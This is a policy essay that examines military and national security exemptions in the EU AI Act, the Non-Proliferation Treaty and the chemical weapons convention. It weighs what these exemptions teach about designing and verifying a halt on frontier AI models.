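The word "exclusively" matters most for products with several kinds of customer. A translation system sold only to armies is outside the Act. If the company also sells it to police forces, the company must comply with the Act, but the armies' own use stays outside. Under Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the exclusion also covers a civilian product that an army adopts, according to the text reprinted by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes, which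 is narrower than the law.

The recital also covers the reverse case. If an army lends its drone-image system to a civilian agency searching for flood victims, the Act applies to that use, even if the loan is temporary, and the agency must make sure the system complies. The exclusion therefore depends on how the software is being used at the time. Recitals guide interpretation of the Act but cannot override its articles.

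### How governments obtained the exclusions

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only AI systems for exclusively military purposes. The member states' governments widened the exclusion to defence and national security in their joint position, which European Sources Online dates to 6 December 2022. Negotiators for the governments and the European Parliament reached an informal agreement on the whole Act a year later. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), traces the wording to a proposed regulation on privacy in electronic communications. Governments tried to add almost the same clause to that regulation in 2021, after losing two court cases about surveillance.

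Civil society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the European Disability Forum, strongly criticised the exclusion. Critics feared that governments would invoke national security to exempt other work, such as border management. The member states have no common definition of national security that would prevent this.

The Council of Europe's convention treats national security and national defence differently. Under Article 3, a state is "not required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Matters of national defence fall outside the convention altogether, with no such condition. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) traces the defence wording to its founding statute, which excludes national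 defence from the organisation's work, and adds that international law still covers military AI.

The national security condition makes less difference than it appears to, because it refers to duties that states already have, such as those under the European Convention on Human Rights, and creates no new inspector or reporting duty. If an intelligence service and a police force share one AI system, the AI convention still covers ordinary police work with it.

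Little is known about what each government wanted. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, found that the drafting group met in confidence and that the states' positions are still not public. Critics accused the United States, which took part as a non-member, of weakening the safeguards and getting civil society groups excluded from the drafting, but Stoyanova cautions that any single state's influence is difficult to document. When she wrote, no state had ratified the convention.

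### A recalled model on a ministry's servers

The AI Act also gives the Commission something close to a power to halt the use of a model. Article 93, as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk (*Article 93*), allows it to request that a provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The article does not mention training, but the Commission can also request "mitigation measures", which might conceivably include a pause.

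A hypothetical developer sells a general-purpose model across the EU and has given one member state's defence ministry a copy of the weights, which the ministry runs on its own servers to analyse intelligence. The model then turns out to help amateurs break into hospital networks. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, can evaluate it with the help of independent experts. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can demand access to the model and its source code. It may then discuss remedies with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers binding. If they fail to agree, the Commission can request a recall. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

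It seems settled that the Commission cannot use Article 93 to order the ministry to delete its copy, because the article gives the Commission power over providers and the ministry is only a user. It also seems settled that the Act does not apply to the ministry's use of its intelligence tool, meaning the model together with the software around it, because the tool is an AI system used exclusively for defence.

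The developer's duties regarding the ministry's copy are open to interpretation. The systems clause covers AI systems, while Article 93 concerns models, which the Act treats as different things. According to Recital 97, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". On a literal reading, the exclusion does not affect the developer's duties, and a recall covers every copy, including the ministry's. The ministry could answer that the competence clause isn't limited to systems, and that taking away a working intelligence tool plainly affects national security. The literal reading seems stronger for new sales and updates, which are the company's business, than for a copy that the ministry already depends on.

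The meaning of "recall" is also uncertain. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure aimed at getting the system returned, taking it out of service or disabling it, but it does not define the recall of a model. Even if the same meaning applies, the developer could do little more than ask for the file back, as with the Pentagon's copies of Claude, so the ministry could probably keep using the model.

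If the developer hosts the model instead, a recall would cut off the ministry along with everyone else. The Commission might avoid this by requesting only a restriction that leaves government customers connected. That would create an access list, for which Article 93 contains no criteria.

A developer might also try to avoid Article 93 by building a version only for defence ministries, much as Anthropic built Claude Gov for American agencies. The Act's definition of making a model available, quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers supplying it for use on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A sale to a ministry appears to fit. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a model usually counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and supplies that system.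 Some purely internal uses are excepted, but not those of models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models. Read literally, this could leave the model under the Act even though the defence system containing it is outside. The governments that negotiated the exclusion probably did not intend this.

### The 2020 surveillance rulings and the developer's position

Two rulings by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, help clarify the developer's legal position. Privacy International, a British campaign group, challenged the bulk transfer of telephone and internet records to Britain's intelligence agencies. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, challenged laws that made companies store such records. Several governments argued that EU law didn't apply, because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member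 state. According to the court's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), a national law that makes telecoms companies keep records or hand them to intelligence agencies falls under the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications, even if its purpose is national security.

The court held that whether that directive applies depends on the involvement of companies. If a state intercepts communications itself and imposes no duty on a provider, the directive does not apply, and national law mostly governs. European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020) similarly interprets the treaty exemption as covering what intelligence agencies do themselves but not what service providers do at their request.

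A ministry that runs its own copy of a recalled model resembles a state doing its own interception. A ministry that relies on the developer's servers is in a weaker position. If its government passed a law ordering the developer to keep the service running for national security reasons, that law would impose a duty on a private company in a field that the EU regulates, and the developer could argue that its obligations under Article 93 still stand. The developer would face a fine from the Commission if it obeyed the national law, and any penalty set by that law if it did not.

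Vogiatzoglou goes further, arguing that Article 2(3) conflicts with the rulings because it excludes private companies' activities as well as the state's. This probably overstates the rulings. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice of the European Union compared the directive before it with the 1995 data protection directive, which excluded all data processing for state security, "regardless of the person carrying out those operations". That was why the court had held in 2006 that the 1995 directive didn't cover airlines' transfers of passenger data to foreign authorities. The systems clause of the AI Act has very similar wording, so the court might accept that the exclusion covers companies too. But the clause doesn't mention models, so a developer's duties as a model provider are easier to defend under EU law.

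The rulings also contain a possible design for a narrower exemption. The court allowed governments to order the general storage of records when they face a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order may last only as long as strictly necessary, though a government can extend it if the threat persists, and it must be open to binding review by a court or an independent body. A similar rule for a halted model would let a government waive the halt until a set date, subject to the same kind of review.

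Such a rule could still become routine. In April 2021, France's highest administrative court found that the threat to the country justified continued general storage of records, as long as the government regularly reassessed that threat.

### Treaty limits, other laws and the missing regulator

Defenders of the exclusion argue that the EU had little choice. The Act's first recital says its purpose is to improve the functioning of the internal market (Council of the European Union, 2024), which is an odd basis for regulating military software. Recital 24 cites the same treaty article on national security that governments relied on in the surveillance cases. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* also argues that public international law governs defence policy.

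Defenders also point out that agencies remain subject to other laws. EU data protection law can still apply if a private company or the police collected the personal data that a system uses. The European Convention on Human Rights binds all EU members, and the Council of Europe notes that security measures interfering with human rights must have a legal basis and be necessary and proportionate.

Critics reply that no AI regulator sees military or intelligence use. A person can complain to a human rights court only after learning that something happened, and intelligence agencies rarely tell people which model they used on them. This objection is even stronger for a halted model, because data protection and human rights laws mainly protect people against misuse of state power. They don't require a ministry to show that it can contain a model that attacks systems outside its task.

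The ministry first decides for itself whether its purpose qualifies, since it has no application to file. The Commission or a national authority could dispute that decision, and the Court of Justice would make the final ruling. The Court's 2020 definition of national security covers the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including protection against terrorism. Ordinary public security stays under EU law, but terrorism and cyberattacks can be matters of both national and public security. Vogiatzoglou points out on Verfassungsblog that a developer selling a system cannot know which kind of threat the customer will use it against.

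Once a use qualifies for the exclusion, the Act treats repairing a flaw the same as exploiting it, and translating documents the same as choosing targets. It also sets no limit on the number of copies, chips or users. Some national parliaments and courts oversee their country's intelligence services, but the Act gives other member states no right to ask which models a ministry runs. The AI Office can test the version of a model that the developer holds, but not one that the ministry has fine-tuned.

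The exclusion has no end date. If the developer later repaired the model and the Commission let it return to the market, the ministry could still be running the old version, and the Act would not require it to install the new one.

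## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its five nuclear-weapon states

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons exempts five states that already had nuclear weapons from its ban, while its other members promise never to acquire them. It is the best-known agreement of this kind. The AI Act's exclusion for defence, by contrast, benefits every EU government equally. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, entered into force on 5 March 1970, and now has about 190 members.

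### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available from UNODA, divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and states without nuclear weapons. Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state may not give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help a state without them to get them. Under Article II, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to make them, receive them or seek help in making them. The five nuclear-weapon states can keep their arsenals because the ban on acquiring weapons applies only to the other group. Their exemption is therefore a scope exclusion rather than a permission granted by any article.

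Article IX(3) determines who is exempt. A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), Britain, France and China had all done so. China was the last, in October 1964. The date had passed 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush to test a bomb and qualify. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, which would mean giving up its arsenal.

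Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs to check that nuclear material from peaceful work does not end up in weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. The preamble to Britain's safeguards agreement notes that the treaty places this duty on the states without weapons (UK government, 2018). Britain voluntarily accepts some inspection, but it can exclude sites for national security reasons.

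In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits every member to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or target for warheads. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must also conclude these negotiations, but it set no deadline.

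A member may leave the treaty under Article X if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Several draft AI agreements borrow this formula. A departing member must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, with a statement of the events. The treaty gives nobody the power to reject the member's reasons.

The treaty leaves it to the five nuclear-weapon states to decide how many nuclear weapons they hold and how they use them, and it gives inspectors no access to those weapons. This exemption has no end date. Any one of the five can veto its removal, because Article VIII requires a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state, to approve an amendment.

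### Why other states accepted this, twice

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty together, and each wanted to keep nuclear weapons from the other's allies and its own. Most other governments could not realistically build them and feared that a neighbour might. West Germany and Japan could have built them, but they had American protection.

Governments outside the two alliances still wanted something in return for signing. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had asked for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations", and Articles IV and VI were largely a response to that request. In late 1967 the United States and Britain also offered to open their civilian nuclear sites to inspection, so that their industries would share the burden of inspection with German and Japanese competitors.

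Another concession was a 25-year time limit, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Members without weapons could therefore expect the five to need their votes once. India still refused to join because it objected to the unequal terms. France and China also stayed out until 1992, so for more than two decades the treaty recognised two nuclear-weapon states that had accepted none of its duties.

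At a conference in New York, the members extended the treaty indefinitely on 11 May 1995. They also strengthened the review process and adopted a set of principles in which they promised a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, talks on ending the production of material for bombs, and steady efforts to reduce arsenals. Arab states had a further demand because Israel, which almost certainly had nuclear weapons, remained outside the treaty. A separate resolution, described in America's Best History, called for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

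The five kept these promises only in part. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Negotiations on bomb material have not produced a treaty, and the Middle East has no such zone. The world's arsenals did shrink, from roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figure cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The two countries' strategic arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time since the early 1970s (Ballawar, *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe*, 2026).

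The members without nuclear weapons gave up their best means of pressing the five to disarm when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. They can complain at a review conference every five years, but the exemption continues even if their complaints go unanswered. Governments negotiating an exemption for a halted AI model would have good reason to make it expire unless those without the exemption vote to renew it.

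### A second exemption, for submarines

The treaty also allows a narrower military exemption for states without nuclear weapons. It bars them from having nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, but not from every military use of nuclear material. A submarine reactor, for example, uses enriched uranium for propulsion rather than an explosion. This fuel is hard to inspect because a navy will not let foreign inspectors aboard whenever they like, and the submarine may spend months at sea.

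The IAEA's governing board dealt with this when it set up Committee 22 to design the standard safeguards agreement. VCDNP (2023), a Vienna research centre, traces the provision to a note from the agency's director general, which included wording on leaving material in non-peaceful activities outside safeguards because the treaty did not prohibit non-explosive military uses. This led to paragraph 14 of the standard agreement, INFCIRC/153. Countries that adopt the standard text usually have it as Article 14 of their own agreements.

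Under the agreement, in the copy that FAS hosts, the state tells the agency that it intends to use nuclear material in a military activity that the treaty does not prohibit. It must make clear that this breaks no earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make weapons from the material while safeguards are suspended. The state and the agency then make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

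The International Atomic Energy Agency must agree to each arrangement, but its agreement covers only timing, procedure and reporting, such as when and how a navy reports its uranium. The agency does not approve the military activity or decide whether the navy needs a submarine, and it receives no classified information about the activity.

Paragraph 14 also sets no maximum quantity. Another part of the same agreement requires the agency to exempt material from safeguards at a state's request, but only up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the uranium adjusted for its enrichment. That is far less than the eight kilograms of plutonium that a first bomb might take by the IAEA's rule of thumb. A submarine reactor can hold hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and under paragraph 14 all of it can leave safeguards.

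### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

No country has yet used the exemption. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* reported in November 2026 that no country had concluded an Article 14 arrangement, and that Australia, Brazil and South Korea were in talks with the IAEA. More than half a century after Committee 22 finished its work, nobody can be sure how much verification there will be in practice under paragraph 14.

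Australia's case arises from AUKUS, a 2021 pact under which the United States and Britain will help it acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Partners Advance Submarine Program, Launch First Pillar II Signature Project* reports that Australia now plans to buy three American Virginia-class submarines already in service, and that American and British boats will start rotating through an Australian base in 2027. The Virginia class runs on weapons-grade uranium. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme, and it will receive the reactors as sealed units, which makes it difficult to divert the fuel secretly. Still, Australia has promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and it will hold enough weapons-grade material for many of them.

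The three partners defended the plan at the IAEA's board in September. In the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), they argue that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion, and that states may transfer material at any level of enrichment if it is not for weapons and the transfer respects safeguards. They also accuse China of raising the subject for political reasons. The legal argument looks sound but narrow, because a transfer can comply with the treaty and still make other governments wonder who will ask for the same thing next.

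Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, raised that possibility within weeks of the pact (PINA, *IAEA chief*, 2021). South Korea now also has an American-backed plan. It had wanted nuclear-powered submarines for 20 years, but American governments refused because they feared proliferation (Dingwall, *The U.S. ally getting nuclear submarines with no AUKUS deal*, 2026). President Trump agreed in October 2025. In September 2026, South Korea formally notified the IAEA that it wanted to start talks under Article 14. It plans to launch its first boat in the mid-2030s (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026).

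AUKUS probably made the South Korean request harder to refuse, but South Korea had the ambition long before the pact. It also plans to use a safer fuel, imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%, whereas weapons typically need more than 90%.

The South Korean case has also exposed a dispute over who decides how the IAEA monitors submarine fuel. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China's ambassador, Li Song, told the board on 18 November that all member states should decide. The United States replied that the agency has the authority to negotiate such arrangements itself. The AUKUS partners and the European Union both expect a finished arrangement to go to the board for "appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the board could reject it. China has an obvious interest in obstructing submarines that could operate against its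 navy, but it has identified a real gap. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid the same dispute by naming the body that approves a military arrangement before anyone applies for one.

Brazil's project, which began in 1979, is the oldest of the three. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that a submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. Brazil mines and enriches its own uranium and is developing its own reactor. In Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026), Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the navy's nuclear programme, discusses Brazil's talks with the IAEA. Grossi has called for strict inspection, and the Brazilian side fears that inspectors would learn sensitive details of the design.

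These projects differ most in who could stop them. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that if the talks with the IAEA went badly, Washington would not trust the country enough to supply nuclear material. A supplier can therefore block the use of an exemption even when inspectors have little power to refuse it. Brazil makes its own fuel, so no supplier can stop its project by withholding fuel. Access to a halted AI model would depend on suppliers in much the same way. An agency that uses a model on an American developer's servers can lose access overnight, as the NSA did in June, but an agency in a country that trained its own model cannot.

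### What the exemption has cost

Members meet to review the treaty about every five years, and in 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes how the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, gave up on an eight-page draft on 22 May, after four weeks. The United States insisted on a sentence ruling out an Iranian bomb. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

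In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) attributes the breakdown of the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences to a single regional issue in each case, rather than to the five nuclear-weapon states' unkept promises. In 2015 the United States blocked a proposal for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

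The 2015 dispute does not fit Goodman's explanation neatly, because the Middle East zone was part of what was promised in return for the 1995 extension. Arab states were trying to get that promise kept, and one of the treaty's sponsors blocked them. The 2022 failure had little to do with disarmament. Iran's complaint in 2026 was partly about the exemption, since an exempt state had bombed inspected facilities in Iran, which is not exempt.

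Other accounts of the 2026 conference give disarmament a larger role in its failure. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) considers Iran the main cause but adds that the talks might have failed anyway over something else. It also blames the five for resisting serious discussion of disarmament. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks the focus on Iran concealed the draft's weaknesses. Negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that negotiators had also cut down and then deleted a paragraph on nuclear sharing, the practice of stationing one country's nuclear weapons with its allies. Less than two months before the conference, France had announced closer nuclear cooperation with eight European partners.

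BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* argues that the deeper problem is that states increasingly treat the treaty's duties as separate, when they are supposed to support one another. If so, an exempt state can enforce Article II against others while postponing its own duties under Article VI. But the review conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without an agreed final document, and the treaty survived. Those of 2000 and 2010 succeeded. Failed conferences are a better measure of members' anger than of the risk that they will leave.

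Some of that anger has gone into a rival treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every member. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. It took effect in 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Its supporters stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the protest somewhat weakened the five nuclear-weapon states' standing without reducing that treaty's membership.

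India's treatment in 2008 hurt the treaty in a different way, because it benefited a state that had refused to sign. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed in response to India's first nuclear test, normally sells reactors and fuel to a state outside the five only if that state accepts safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In September 2008 the group waived this rule for India after pressure from the United States. India agreed to separate its civilian and military programmes, open the civilian part to inspection and continue its pause in testing. It kept its weapons and gained access to the trade that other countries had earned by forgoing them. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. China later agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an older contract covered them.

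The waiver brought more of India's reactors under inspection, and no member left the treaty over it. But it made the rule look negotiable for a large country with powerful allies. A halt agreement that barred outsiders from buying advanced chips or using frontier models would come under the same pressure the first time a major power wanted an exemption for an ally outside the agreement.

North Korea is the only member to have left the treaty and built a bomb. It joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, which has made little practical difference. North Korea has not allowed IAEA inspectors into the country since 2009. Birchall (2026), in *UN Nuclear Watchdog Voices “Serious Concern” As North Korea Expands Uranium Enrichment*, reports that the exterior of a new extension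 to an enrichment plant there was complete by late October.

Resentment of the five probably explains little of this, since North Korea had strong security motives and inspectors had caught it misreporting its nuclear material. An exempt state's conduct matters more to what happened afterwards. In 2026 several governments wanted the conference to call on North Korea to give up its weapons, but Russia objected and the reference was dropped from the final text. An exempt state with a say over enforcement can protect a violator when that suits its other interests.

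### Do unkept promises spread weapons?

Diplomats have argued for decades that if the five don't disarm, other states will lose their reasons not to acquire weapons. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, broke this argument into separate causal claims in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) and compared each with the available historical evidence. For example, progress on disarmament might strengthen a norm against nuclear weapons, persuade governments to support tougher inspections, or help politicians who oppose a national bomb. It might also backfire if an ally that relied on American nuclear weapons lost confidence in them and built its own. Knopf concluded that disarmament probably helps non-proliferation, but only modestly, because threats and alliances usually matter more.

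Brazil's history fits this conclusion. Brazilian politicians have complained for decades that the treaty is unequal. In August 2026, President Lula said that a country of Brazil's size could not keep its head bowed forever, and that its nuclear-powered submarine would help it stand alongside members of the Security Council, as Kyunghyang Shinmun's *브라질 핵잠수함 사업 강행* reported. Presidential candidate Renan Santos went further and called for work towards a bomb. But in Correio Braziliense's *Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?* (2026), the historian Carlo Patti explains that Brazil has no nuclear weapons because it has never faced a threat serious enough to need them.

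The resentment has still affected inspection. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament, and Brazil has not adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Brazil is only one country, and it has a separate reason to resist inspection because its navy has secrets to protect. But its case suggests that a halt with an unequal exemption might keep its members while making them less willing to accept the intrusive checks that a halt on AI training would badly need.

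Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) that states that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even when compared with states that were similarly willing to join treaties. A simple comparison of members and non-members would overstate the treaty's effect, because states that never wanted a bomb are the most likely to join. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating each state's willingness to make such commitments from its record of joining other treaties.

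Fuhrmann and Lupu's results are fairly good evidence that an unequal treaty can restrain its members, though no statistical correction can fully recover what a government privately wanted. The results don't establish that the inequality is harmless, because they cover the treaty as a whole and there is no comparable treaty without the exemption. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. That number comes from old fears, not measurement, but strikingly few states have acquired the bomb.

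### How well the treaty fits a halted AI model

The treaty has become a common model for AI proposals. Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, has called in Foreign Affairs for "an AI equivalent" of it, in which Washington would negotiate safety principles with China and other powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, much as they do with bomb material. The great powers would keep their own AI and deter one another from racing ahead.

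Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which reports Mallaby's proposal, rejects the comparison. It points out that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the treaty, and argues that American power did more than the treaty to prevent proliferation, because allies under American protection did not need their own weapons. The argument about allies is persuasive and agrees with Patti's view of Brazil and Knopf's emphasis on security. The count of four is weaker evidence, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and only North Korea built its weapons after promising not to. The fairer criticism is that the treaty could not bind the states that most wanted a bomb, and an AI halt would have the same weakness if it left out the countries most determined to build frontier models.

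A halt that exempted existing models would, like the treaty, reward whoever was ahead on a given date. The treaty's drafters could choose that date fairly easily because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide, only five states had managed one, and no other state tested one until 1974. A developer, however, can finish training a model without outsiders noticing. Developers would also race to finish before a future cutoff, while a cutoff 18 months in the past, like the one the treaty set in 1968, would exempt only models that newer ones had already overtaken.

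The exemption would also lose its value sooner. The five have kept their lead in nuclear weapons for more than half a century, but the two open-weight AI models that AISI tested were only months behind closed ones in cyber ability. Unless a halt also stopped the countries and companies just behind the leaders, an exemption for the leaders' armed forces might protect a real advantage for less than a year.

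Nuclear weapons are also useful to their owners mainly when they are not fired. No state has exploded one in war since 1945. An intelligence agency benefits from a halted model only by running it, perhaps thousands of times a day, and each use could harm other states without their knowing who attacked them. The treaty's other members could tolerate an arsenal that nobody fired, but they would find it harder to tolerate a model being used to read their diplomats' messages while their own agencies had to do without it.

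Inspectors would also have a harder job with AI models than with nuclear material. Under IAEA safeguards, they measure the material a plant holds, compare it with the records and report how much is missing. This accounting works because uranium can't be duplicated. A model's weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original intact, so finding every declared copy in place doesn't show whether undeclared copies exist. A small quantity limit wouldn't have the same effect either, because a single copy of a model contains the entire capability, whereas one kilogram of plutonium is too little for a bomb.

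Paragraph 14 is a better template than the exemption for the five nuclear-weapon states, because any member without nuclear weapons can use it and those that do must report. If a navy wanted to use a halted model to find flaws in its ships' software, its government could notify an inspectorate, promise not to use the model to train or design a successor, declare the number of copies and chips, and state how long ordinary checks would stop. The inspectorate would agree to the reporting rules without learning what the navy found.

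The final step of paragraph 14 would be the hardest to reproduce for AI. Inspectors can measure reactor fuel again after it leaves a submarine and estimate how much should remain, but they can't measure whether a navy that returns a model has kept a copy. The promise about successors would be just as hard to check, because a halted model, unlike a warhead in storage, can help its owner build the next one. An AI version would therefore need to keep the model on hardware that inspectors could monitor throughout the exempt period, which is the kind of monitoring paragraph 14 lets navies avoid.

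## Permitted defensive work under the chemical and biological weapons conventions

The conventions on chemical and biological weapons ban the weapons for every member, unlike the nuclear treaty, which lets five members keep theirs. Both conventions allow protective work, since an army can't be sure its gas masks stop a nerve agent until it tests them against one. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, limits the quantities of the most dangerous chemicals used in this work, and inspectors check them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no quantity limit and no inspectors.

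### The one-tonne allowance

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the chemical convention and publishes its text. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a "purpose not prohibited" and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The purposes, listed in paragraph 9, are peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that don't depend on toxicity (a poisonous rocket fuel, for example), and law enforcement. A general who claimed to need 500 tonnes of nerve agent to test masks would fail on quantity, even if he were sincere. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), describes the objective test of types and quantities as a protection against abuse of the test of intent.

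Schedule 1 of the convention lists the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Part VI of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows members to use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, so a police force can't rely on the law-enforcement exception to get them. A country may also hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, and acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

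A state must normally make these chemicals at a "single small-scale facility" that its government approves. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, which makes it harder to turn the laboratory into a weapons factory. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Sites working on research, medicine or pharmaceuticals may make up to 10 kilograms a year each, and laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for those civilian purposes don't have to declare their production. All of this counts towards the one-tonne limit.

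A government must send the OPCW a detailed description of a new facility at least 180 days before work begins, and agree on inspection procedures. It must also forecast what the facility will make and why at least 90 days before each year starts, and report what the facility made, used and stored within 90 days after the year ends. Inspectors visit to check these figures and may monitor the site with instruments. At the 10-kilogram sites, they also check that the quantities fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemicals. The allowance has no end date, and each government decides for itself whether it needs nerve agent, but it can't set the limit on its holdings or be the only one to count them.

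### What inspectors have found, and missed

The OPCW (2025) listed 28 Schedule 1 facilities in 24 countries at the end of 2024. Its inspectors visited 11 of them that year, the same number as in 2010 and 2018. At that rate, they would visit a typical facility every two or three years. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) shows that 21 of the 24 countries sent their forecasts for 2026 on time, including rivals such as the United States, China, Iran, India and Pakistan.

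Britain's facility is at Porton Down, a military research laboratory. Figures in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) show a Schedule 1 inspection every second year since 2013, and the one in 2025 left no unresolved issues. The laboratory evidently has secrets to protect, but it has admitted foreign inspectors for decades.

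The chemical convention also had to deal with material that already existed, as a training halt would. Eight countries declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Members had withdrawn a tiny share of these stocks, just under three tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals, for permitted purposes. This is the convention's closest parallel to keeping a halted model for defensive work. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) reports that the six declared transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals between countries in 2017 totalled less than a third of a gram. This suggests that the one-tonne limit is generous for at least some kinds of defensive research, although transfers don't measure how much facilities make.

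The known violations happened outside the declared facilities, where a cap has no effect. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, declared an arsenal and then amended its declaration 20 times as OPCW staff questioned the gaps. The amendments added a production facility and four research facilities. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues staff had raised were still open. Inspectors gained better access after the Syrian government fell, and in July 2025 the head of the OPCW (2025) said he had no doubt that the old authorities had continuously tried to mislead them. The Syrian Network for Human Rights reports that the new authorities declared more facilities, munitions and storage sites in June 2026. The inspectors deserve some credit for questioning the false declaration, which gave them specific claims to disprove. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspected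 site in another country, but none did in the convention's first 27 years.

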